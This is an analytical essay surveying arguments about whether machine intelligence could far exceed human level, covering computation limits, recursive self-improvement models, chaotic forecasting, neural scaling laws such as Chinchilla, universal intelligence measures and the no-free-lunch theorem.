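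In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a limit on computing speed in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to change from one distinct state to another at most 4E/h times per second, where h is Planck's constant. A 1-kilogram computer that used all the energy in its mass could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Nobody is likely to build one, because it would be a plasma at around a billion degrees.

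Ma and Guo give speeds of about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second for a modern graphics processor and 6 × 10¹⁸ for the human brain. Lloyd's limit is about 10³² times higher than even this very high estimate for the brain. Practical limits will stop engineers well before they reach it, but known physics gives no reason to expect them to stop near the brain's level.

Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, go further and infer that no physical limit prevents machines from becoming much more intelligent than people in every respect. That inference depends on how much ability the extra computing power adds, which may be very little for some problems.

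### What if better minds are much harder to design?

The writer Ramez Naam argued against runaway growth in AI by pointing to the difficulty of designing a mind. He calculated that if the work needed to design a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The AI has an intelligence of 2 and can do 2 units of work, so its successor would have an intelligence of the square root of 2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.

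This calculation contradicts its own starting point. It assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can design a mind with an intelligence of 1, but in the example the team has just built one with an intelligence of 2. If the team's work is enough to reach 2, a mind of intelligence x can design one of intelligence

2√x.

The AI's successor would then have an intelligence of 2.83, 41% more than the AI. Later generations would reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, approaching 4. Naam used this starting point in a follow-up post, where he defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and shared a reader's graph of several such curves, most of which levelled off. His model therefore predicts a ceiling at four times the original team's ability, rather than a decline.

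The essayist Gwern replies to Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI would never have to accept a worse successor, because it could copy itself. He also objects that Naam gives every generation the same amount of computation. If extra computation multiplied the work a mind could do, a hundred times as much computation would raise the ceiling from 4 to 400. He also argues that growth doesn't have to continue forever to matter, as long as it ends well above the human level.

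For some problems, the work grows much faster than the square of the problem's size. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. If each extra city doubled the work, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more cities. But this kind of estimate applies to methods that guarantee a perfect answer even in the worst case. Gwern notes that researchers have solved a problem with 85,900 cities and found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Naam's other examples include protein folding, where AlphaFold 2 now predicts many structures accurately without simulating the physics exactly.

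Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says such limits would plausibly apply to brains as much as to computers. To outdo us, machines would only need better shortcuts than those we evolved. A small advantage can also add up. Based on their ratings, the 2016 chess program Komodo should score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his best, and would therefore win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

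These are good reasons to reject the idea that hard problems must keep AI near the human level, but they don't show that more intelligence always brings large gains. For example, nobody knows a practical shortcut for breaking well-designed encryption, and a machine much cleverer than us might not find one either.

### Can greater intelligence see further ahead?

In *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), the computer scientist Curry Guinn argues that the main purpose of cognition is to predict the future and plan for it. Since some futures are almost impossible to predict, he thinks machines may end up only slightly more capable than people, however much computing power they have.

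One of his examples is a rule that gives an object a new position every second:

new position = (old position)² − 1.9.

The rule has no randomness, but it is *chaotic*, meaning that a tiny error in the starting position grows until the forecast is useless. If the error is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom, the forecast works for 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends this to only 74 seconds, because each extra decimal place adds about four seconds. Even if the error were 10⁻³⁵ metres, which Guinn treats as the smallest that physics allows, the forecast would last only about three times as long as with the atom-sized error. In a similar test with three bodies moving under gravity, it would last 5.6 times as long.

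This limit applies to every forecaster, and in some fields people may already be close to it. Guinn cites research that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 or 16 days, while current forecasts are useful for roughly 10. So something like the limit argument may well be correct for weather.

The limit on forecasting chaotic systems leaves many uses of intelligence unaffected, such as proving a theorem or designing an engine. People can also control many things they can't predict. Someone balancing a broom on their palm can't predict which way it will tip in ten seconds, but can keep it upright by watching it and correcting each wobble. A machine with faster reactions could do this with systems that move too quickly for people.

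*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) makes a related argument. It uses a mathematical model of an agent that updates its beliefs as evidence comes in, and finds important limits on how much the agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. But a machine could also improve its predictions by collecting more data.

Guinn's other main example is chess. He gave the program Stockfish 100 half-finished games and let it examine different numbers of possible positions before choosing a move. He then compared its choices with the three best moves from a search of 17 billion positions. Longer searches helped a lot at first and then much less. Beyond about 500,000 positions, doubling the search changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time.

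Guinn concedes that a player who found a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. More seriously, the experiment compares Stockfish's moves with those from its own longest search, so it can't detect any move better than the ones that search finds. Guinn himself mentions that AlphaZero, a neural-network program, heavily defeated Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. The diminishing returns he measured came from searching longer with one design, and a different design did better.

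### Problems that no program can solve

The best-known undecidable problem is the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop or run forever. One argument from computability theory, the study of which problems programs can solve, is that superintelligence is out of reach for a similar reason.

The argument starts from the fact that a mind is more like an interactive system than a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which receives all its input at the start. *Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation* (2007) describes interactive systems as always running, with inputs that can depend on their earlier outputs and on the outside world. In this argument, minds are interactive machines that also evolve over time, in ways that no single program fixes in advance. In theory, these machines can do more than a Turing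 machine, and they form an endless series of levels.

It then places human intelligence no higher than a level called Σ₂. This level contains questions of the form "is there an x such that something holds for every y?", where a program can check any particular x and y. An example is whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. The difficulty of some Σ₂ problems grows faster than any function a computer could calculate, so even exponential growth in computing power wouldn't solve them. If superintelligence means going beyond this level, faster computers can't achieve it.

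The argument's weak point is that Σ₂, its upper limit on what people can do, is far above anything people are known to do. People can't even solve the halting problem, which is easier. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than any human and still be nowhere near Σ₂.

It's also doubtful that interaction makes a real machine more powerful than a Turing machine in this sense. *Practical intractability* (2012) argues that nobody could physically build the machines that supposedly have this extra power. It adds that Alan Turing's theory already covers interaction, by letting a machine consult an outside source during its calculation.

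*The Singularity May Be Near* argues that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but that a machine doesn't have to solve them to be superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

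## Do artificial neural networks scale as brains do?

Engineers can build one artificial network design in many sizes, train every version on the same text and measure how performance changes, which nobody can do with brains.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with transformers of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training texts ranged from 22 million to 23 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. They found a power law for each resource when the others weren't holding the model back:

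| Resource | Exponent | Effect of doubling it on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | Falls by 5.1% |
| Training data | −0.095 | Falls by 6.4% |
| Compute | −0.050 | Falls by 3.4% |

A network's shape affected its loss much less than its size did. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similar-sized one with 48 narrower layers. The curves showed no sign of levelling off, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must level off before the loss reaches zero.

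### Where the loss levels off

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and the amount of text should each grow about 3.2 times.

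Hoffmann and colleagues thought part of the disagreement came from the *learning rate*, the size of the adjustments a model makes during training. Developers usually start with large adjustments and shrink them towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so their figures for short training were measured while the adjustments were still large. By Hoffmann's account, this made training on less text look worse than it is. Most of Kaplan's models were also smaller than Hoffmann's, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

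To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on over four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

They also fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second and third terms are the extra loss from a finite model and from finite training text, respectively.

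*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed the data behind this formula and found that the published values fit that data poorly. The table shows both sets of values and what each predicts if Chinchilla doubles from 70 to 140 billion parameters while still training on 1.4 trillion tokens. Losses are in nats per token (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.339 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
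| B and β | 410.7 and 0.285 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from finite training | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Extra loss from finite size, before doubling | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from finite size, after doubling | 0.067 | 0.064 |
| Total loss before doubling | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Total loss after doubling | 1.903 | 1.956 |

Both fits predict that doubling the model cuts the loss by about 0.9%, but they give different estimates of how much improvement is left. Chinchilla's loss is 0.23 nats above the floor in the original fit and 0.16 in the corrected one, so reanalysing the same experiments cut the estimated remaining improvement by nearly a third. If hundreds of controlled training runs leave the floor this uncertain, we can't learn much from a handful of primate species about where a curve for brains would level off.

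The formula also shows how a shortage of one resource can cause a plateau. If Chinchilla were made ever larger but trained on the same text, its loss would never fall by more than about 4%. A single doubling of both model size and training text would cut the loss by about 2%, but would take four times the compute.

The floor is a property of the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a different collection of text and got a floor of about 1.87. A model that reached the floor would predict the next line of a half-finished proof as well as any possible reader could from the earlier lines alone. So the floor limits how well anything can predict that text, but the limit is very high and doesn't show that intelligence levels off near ours.

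The formula's main recommendation has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute C:

D/N = K·C^((α−β)/(α+β)),

where K is a constant. If α and β are equal, the ratio never changes. With a thousand times the compute, the original values would raise it by about 80%, while the corrected ones would lower it by only 16%, so the correction brings the formula closer to equal growth.

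Other formulas may predict better. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Hoffmann laws. On one set of training runs, its error in predicting the performance of larger models was about a third of that of Hoffmann's formula, though the two did almost equally well on the most distant predictions. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than Hoffmann's formula suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

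### Learning from rewards and thinking for longer

Today's models also improve in ways that these laws don't cover. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries things and learns from rewards. *From generative AI to the brain*, by the physicist Claudius Gros, gives a rule based on earlier work with programs that learn board games this way. If models A and B differ only in size, their performances P are related by

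P_A/(P_A + P_B) ≈ N_A/(N_A + N_B).

If we read the left side as A's chance of beating B, a model twice as large as its opponent wins two games in three, and one ten times as large wins about ten in eleven. The rule sets no limit on how strong a model can get by growing, but it must eventually fail in any game that can be played perfectly, since no model, however large, can beat a perfect player.

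Progress during this kind of training can be uneven. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes how the Go program AlphaGo Zero made large gains from small amounts of extra training and then hit plateaus.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues mainly study the compute a model spends while answering, either by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts. In experiments, accuracy often rises linearly with the logarithm of this compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points. They derive this pattern from a theoretical model in which a system searches through a network of skills and can fail at each step.

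A simpler example gives much the same result. Suppose a test has equal numbers of four kinds of problem, which a model solves in 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of its attempts. Suppose also that the model always recognises a correct answer.

| Attempts per problem | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly another quarter of the test, because it can then solve one more kind of problem. The straight line therefore depends on the mix of problems as much as on the model. It also depends on being able to check answers, which is easy for a formal proof and much harder for a business plan.

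Extra thinking can also restart stalled progress. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that on some tasks, making models larger had stopped improving results until researchers let the models reason step by step. The laws of brain anatomy have no counterpart to this, since a brain's volume doesn't depend on how long a person or animal thinks about a problem.

### Equal exponents can describe unrelated things

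Kaplan and colleagues found that the amount of text a network needs to avoid overfitting (learning its examples too closely) grows as the 0.74 power of the network's size. Brain mass in mammals grows as roughly the 0.75 power of body mass. These exponents are almost equal, but they relate different quantities, so we can't infer anything about intelligence from the match.

Exponents can also look different when they describe nearly the same thing. Kaplan and Hoffmann both studied transformers trained on text, but Kaplan's exponent for model size is 0.076 (ignoring the sign) and Hoffmann's is 0.339. Kaplan's law has no floor, so its exponent applies to the whole loss, while Hoffmann's applies only to one part of the loss above the floor. If text is unlimited, Hoffmann's whole curve has a slope on logarithmic axes of about 0.11 at 100 million parameters, 0.06 at a billion and 0.03 at 10 billion,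 a range that includes Kaplan's figure.

Comparing structure with structure would be fairer. In Kaplan's transformers, the number of parameters is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of their width, so tripling the width gives nine times as many connections. In Hofman's comparison of monkeys and humans, tripling the processing units gave only six times as many long-distance axons. However, engineers chose the transformer's exponent of 2 when they designed its layers, so it doesn't show how thinking systems have to grow.

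*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* says that the scaling laws for language models parallel "the scaling dynamics observed in biological neural systems". It argues by analogy, reports no new measurements, and doesn't claim that the two kinds of system are equivalent.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues draw a more useful comparison, between the scaling of body parts and the best way to divide a compute budget. Both describe how a system divides limited resources, and both can change. Brain size scales with body size differently in humans and their relatives, in other primates, and in other mammals, because evolution put different pressures on them. Similarly, the best model size changes when developers must pay for millions of answers as well as for training.

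Inferring a limit on ability from a loss exponent can also mislead. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) combines Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 with an S-shaped curve for scores on a multiple-choice test. The curve levels off near 95%, which Shukla presents as a wall. But S-shaped curves always level off, and scores on this test can't exceed 100%, as on the cup test for primates.

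He also treats 0.34 as the exponent for compute, when it is the exponent for model size. If developers divide their compute in the best way, the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of about 0.15, or 0.18 in the corrected fit. (Shukla does expect progress to continue by other routes, such as better designs.)

### What determines an exponent?

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe one theory, the *quantization hypothesis*, which treats knowledge as a large number of separate units. It assumes that the number of units a network can learn is proportional to its size.

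Suppose a network learns the most useful units first, and failing to learn the k-th unit adds an amount proportional to k^−(1+α) to the loss. After the network learns n units, the loss from the unlearned ones is roughly proportional to n^−α, which is a power law. With α = 0.34, learning twice as many units removes about 21% of that loss. In this theory, α depends on how quickly units become less useful as they get rarer, which is a property of the material, not the network.

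A geometric argument also suggests that how fast error falls with more examples depends on the task, whatever system is learning it. If similar cases have similar answers, a learner's error depends on how far a new case is from the nearest one it has seen. Halving that distance takes twice as many examples if the cases lie along a line, four times as many if they cover a surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. Error therefore falls as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples, and the exponent 1/d is smaller for tasks that vary in more ways.

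If either theory is right, people could change an exponent by choosing the training data. For example, they could include rare but useful knowledge more often than it appears in ordinary text.

The evidence on architecture is mixed. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape has little effect on its performance. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Their size and data should both grow as the square root of compute, as with ordinary models, but the diffusion models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data.

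The two kinds of model could still improve at different rates. The best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), which is one half whenever α and β are equal. A design with both exponents at 0.1 and one with both at 0.4 would divide their compute the same way, but the second would improve much faster.

A scaling law for any cognitive system would therefore need to specify the task, the data and the measure of success. If the data determine the exponent, a brain and a machine that learned from the same experience might share it, which would be a kind of shared constraint. But the exponent only measures how fast each one improves as it grows. The two could start from very different levels of performance, and the machine could learn from other data, which could change its exponent.

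### How long would a doubled brain take to train?

Gros estimates that a brain twice the normal size would need 60 years to train instead of 15, based on the rule that training compute grows as the square of model size. This rule follows from Hoffmann's finding that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to model size, since compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data. Gros defines compute as all the resources used in training, including chips and time, but then treats it as time alone.

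If the doubled brain also computes twice as fast, because it has twice as many synapses, training takes 30 years. We get the same answer from experience, since the doubled brain needs twice as much, and collecting it at the usual rate takes twice as long. Training would take 60 years only if the larger brain also took in experience at half the normal speed.

Gros adds that the person with the larger brain would do worse than other people for the first 40 or 50 years, because performance stays fairly flat for most of training and rises late. By contrast, Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of performance.

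We can estimate from Hoffmann's formula that a Chinchilla model with twice as many parameters would match the original's loss with 66% of the text, or 57% using the corrected values. If all the original text corresponds to 15 years of experience, the doubled brain would need 8.5 to 10 years to reach the level an ordinary brain reaches in 15.

| Assumption | Time |
|---|---|
| Four times the compute, at normal speed | 60 years |
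| Four times the compute, at twice the speed | 30 years |
| Only enough experience to match an ordinary 15-year-old | 8.5 to 10 years |

The last row assumes that a brain is in the same position on the curve as Chinchilla, and nobody knows whether it is. But the formula gives less than 15 years wherever the brain is on the curve, because a larger model always has a lower loss on the same data. These scaling laws therefore don't support Gros's reason why a long childhood would have limited brain size. It may well have done so for other reasons, and Gros also mentions the energy that brains use.

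### Evolving eyes and brains in a simulation

Nobody can rerun evolution with larger brains, but *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025) simulated a simple version. The artificial animals were spheres that moved around a virtual world. Each generation of 16 learned a task through reinforcement learning, and the most successful designs shaped the next generation.

The animals started with a single eye containing one light receptor. Those that had to get through a maze mostly evolved seven small eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each. Those that had to tell food from poison evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each.

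The team then varied the sharpness of the eyes and the size of the neural network, which had two hidden layers of up to 512 neurons each. Performance improved as a power law of network size, with exponents of 0.69 for the maze, 0.74 for finding food and 0.59 for finding moving food. The main text doesn't define the quantity in these formulas, so they're hard to compare with the laws for language models. Still, the same kind of network had a different exponent for each task, which fits the idea that exponents depend on what a system is learning.

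Larger networks helped only when the eyes were sharp enough. With blurry eyes, performance reached a level that adding neurons could not improve. Someone who studied only the animals with blurry eyes might have concluded that larger brains had stopped helping because of a limit in the brain rather than in the eyes. A longer memory of recent images also made up for some missing neurons, especially when the food moved.

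Another experiment shows that a change of design can end a plateau. At first, the animals could change only the size of their pupils. A smaller pupil gives a sharper image but lets in less light, so they evolved near-pinhole eyes and stopped improving. After 30 generations, the researchers let some of them evolve lenses. Performance dropped at first because the early lenses had random shapes, but later lenses focused light well enough for the pupils to open again. By generation 130, these animals could reliably find food, while those without lenses found it only by chance.

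These networks were tiny and each animal had only one task, so we can't infer from the results how large a real brain should be. But they show, in a system where researchers control every part, that a plateau can depend on something other than brain size.

### Do larger models match brains better?

Researchers can also test whether larger artificial networks are more like brains. They show the same pictures to people and to a vision model, then use the model's internal activity to predict the people's brain activity.

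*Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models* (2023) did this with 4,500 samples to fit the predictions and 500 to test them. Across all the models, larger ones didn't consistently predict brain activity better. Within one family of models, accuracy seemed to rise steadily with the logarithm of size, especially for brain areas that handle more complex features. But that family had only three sizes, too few to show whether this trend is about to change.

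The match between models and brain recordings must eventually level off, because the recordings contain noise that no model can predict. Models could still get better at vision after that. A model that sees better than people may do so by working differently from the brain, in which case the match could get worse as the model improves.

### Can one architecture grow into every other?

*The Giant Hippocampus*, which the independent researcher Jaeho Seol wrote with the help of language models, argues that enlarging a design adds capacity but not new kinds of structure. Areas of the cortex differ in structure. For example, the area that first receives visual signals has a dense fourth layer, while an area that tracks motion has thick fifth and sixth layers. But a transformer repeats one kind of block, whether it processes text, images or sound.

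Seol compares the transformer to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that links memories and puts events in order. He thinks the transformer lacks other parts that a mind needs, such as a gate that controls which information gets through and a working memory that protects information from interference.

Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks. Seol calls this "clone partitioning" and doesn't count it as real variety, because the experts usually have the same structure and differ only in what they have learned.

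Seol's argument is a good reason not to assume that a larger transformer will acquire every ability. But a system doesn't need a separate part for each ability if a general one can learn to do the same job. His own example from vision suggests that this is sometimes possible. Transformers have less built-in knowledge of how images are arranged than convolutional networks, an older design, but training on far more images made up for this and let them perform as well. Seol proposes comparing a network of five different modules with an ordinary transformer, but he reports no results.

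AI systems also don't have to be a single network. AlphaGo, which reached superhuman play at Go in 2016, used one network to suggest moves, another to judge positions and a search procedure to look ahead. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, merged the two networks into one but still played far better with search than without it. Hoffmann and colleagues mention language models that look up passages in a separate store of text, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe systems in which a second model checks the first one's answers.

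AlphaGo Zero's success suggests that engineers may need fewer specialised networks than Seol expects, but its reliance on search supports his view that one network isn't always enough. If he's right about transformers, they could stop improving at some tasks however large they become. Engineers would then have to add new parts, just as the simulated animals had to evolve lenses.

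## Is there one scale of intelligence, and must gains on it be paid for elsewhere?

If a transformer stopped improving at some tasks but kept improving at others, it would be hard to say whether its intelligence had levelled off. The limit argument and the growth argument both refer to a human level, which suggests that every mind has a place on a single scale.

Kelly doesn't believe in such a scale. He names eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says that science has no measure for ranking them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. A calculator beats us at arithmetic and can do almost nothing else. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects AI to exceed us in many of these dimensions, but he doesn't expect any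 one system to do everything better than we do. He points out that machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

If Kelly is right that intelligence has no single scale, this weakens both the growth argument and the limit argument, because there is no single level for machines to stop at. Each ability would have its own limit. It would be strange if all of those limits were close to the human level, and the limit for arithmetic clearly isn't. Kelly has to set aside his own point about dimensions to ask whether humans might already be the maximum.

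### Familiar and strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful case against a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, so anyone who wants a single score has to list the tasks, decide how much each one counts and decide how to combine the results. Two equally reasonable methods might give the same system very different scores.

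Using humans as the standard doesn't solve this problem. Almost all our plans would fail in interstellar space or the deep sea, and we can't talk to dolphins by echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would be unfair of a dolphin to call us unintelligent for that. They think it is similarly unfair of us to judge a chess program by how well it finds its way to city hall.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it works. They expect AI to be *strange*, with superhuman skill in some areas and mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same area. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people don't notice, yet an image-recognition program will label it as something else. Some critics take this as proof that the program never understood the picture, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel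 cite 2019 experiments in which such programs were responding consistently to features that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from them that we lack general intelligence.

So we can infer little about a system's other abilities from a ridiculous mistake or a high score on an IQ test. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that people can still compare a radically non-human AI with humans on reasoning, planning or learning, one dimension at a time.

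### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define a single scale that doesn't depend on which tasks people happen to value. They wanted an absolute measure because IQ only compares people with one another. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the *agent*, which can be any system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Each μ is an *environment*, such as a game of chess, which sets the goal by giving out rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

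K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. Legg and Hutter based this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58, but it is needlessly complicated.

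The table shows how the formula works for an invented world with only three environments.

| Complexity of the environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.001 | 0.078 |

The specialist is perfect at the most complex task, but the generalist's score is about 80 times as high. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that records which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one. They don't know how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so they think some learning algorithms might score nearly as high as people, or even higher.

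*AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed so far, giving more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, explains that real programs can approximate AIXI and get closer to it with more compute. But the brute-force versions need rapidly growing compute to keep improving at a steady rate.

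On this scale, Kelly is right that intelligence is finite. The weights add up to at most 1, and the total reward in each environment is also at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. But this ceiling comes from how the scale is defined, like the 100% ceiling on the cup test for primates, and we can't tell from the formula how far below it people are.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a *reference machine*, a simple universal computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. Even a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

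Legg and Hutter accepted that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. But eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that intelligence on this scale is "entirely subjective" and that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI behave very badly.

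The problem is worse for agents than for systems that only make predictions. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the reference machine adds no more than a fixed number of errors in sequence prediction, but AIXI has no such guarantee. A forecaster sees what happened even when its prediction is wrong, whereas an agent that starts out convinced that a door leads to disaster may never open it and so never discover its mistake. Choosing a "natural" reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because researchers need another reference machine to judge which ones are natural.

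*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight.

The measure is also hard to use. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only get closer and closer to the true value, which makes a practical test difficult to build. Legg and Hutter describe a related test that is practical, the C-Test, in which people continue letter sequences whose complexity researchers have calculated. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and harder ones go up to 14. Difficulty therefore has a definite meaning, which it lacks in ordinary IQ tests, but the C-Test covers only pattern-finding and doesn't require anyone to act.

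Legg and Hutter showed that a single scale for all minds is possible, but there are many such scales, and two of them can rank the same two minds in opposite orders. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection therefore still applies.

### Better at nearly everything

We don't always need a single scale to compare two minds. If one tennis player serves, returns and volleys better than another, she is the better player however much each skill counts. Likewise, a machine that did every mental task better than people would be more intelligent on any sensible scale. Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless is therefore too strong, though it's a fair warning about systems that are better at some tasks and worse at others.

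*From AGI to ASI* uses definitions of this kind. It defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough standard, it would have to do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and do so at least ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

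These definitions don't require choosing weights, but they are very hard to meet because a system has to be far ahead in almost everything at once. Some people doubt that this is possible even in principle.

### Does the no-free-lunch theorem apply to minds?

Kelly argues that engineers can never optimise every dimension of a design, so a mind that does everything can't match specialised minds at what they do best. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, describes how Hoel developed this into a general principle. Hoel argues that improving a mind at one thing makes it worse at something else. No organism could thrive in every environment, and he thinks no mind could excel at every problem either. If he's right, specialists would outcompete any generalist.

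The principle takes its name from the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that search a finite set of options for good ones and never check the same option twice. A problem f assigns each option one of a finite number of values. For any two methods A and B, any number of checks m, and any sequence d of values that the checks might turn up,

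Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B),

where both sums run over every possible problem f. P is the probability that the method finds exactly that sequence. If every problem is equally likely, all methods therefore perform equally well on average, whichever way we score the values they find.

For example, suppose you are looking for mushrooms in three spots in a row, A, B and C, and have time to check two. You start at A. With the "stay close" method, you check B next if you find mushrooms at A, and C if you don't. With the "move away" method, you do the opposite.

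| Where the mushrooms are | Spots found by staying close | Spots found by moving away |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Staying close and moving away each win in two cases, and their averages are equal. But mushrooms tend to grow in patches. If they always grew in two neighbouring spots, only "A and B" and "B and C" would be possible. If these were equally common, staying close would find an average of 1.5 spots and moving away would find only 1.

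The theorem has little bearing on minds because it gives every possible problem equal weight, and almost all possible problems have no pattern to find. Nearly all the pictures that a million black or white pixels could form look like static, and fewer than one in 500 has a description even 10 bits shorter than the full list of pixels. The problems that people care about usually do have patterns. Nearby places have similar weather, a key that opened a door yesterday will probably open it today, and most sentences follow grammatical rules. A mind that exploits such patterns can do better at many real tasks at once, and it only has to do worse on problems that nobody faces.

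The theorem implies that, averaged over all possible problems, a person searches no better than a mouse, or than someone who picks options at random. Yet people are much better than mice at most problems that either would want to solve. The theorem is compatible with this gap, so it must also be compatible with a machine that is as far ahead of us as we are of mice.

Legg and Hutter similarly argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their own measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. They accept that a more general theorem might limit the intelligence of agents that real computers can run, but they didn't know of one.

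### Do human abilities compete with one another?

The principle could still be true even though the theorem doesn't prove it. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* objects that people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others. If improving one ability usually weakened another, people who are good with numbers would tend to be bad with words, but the opposite seems to be true.

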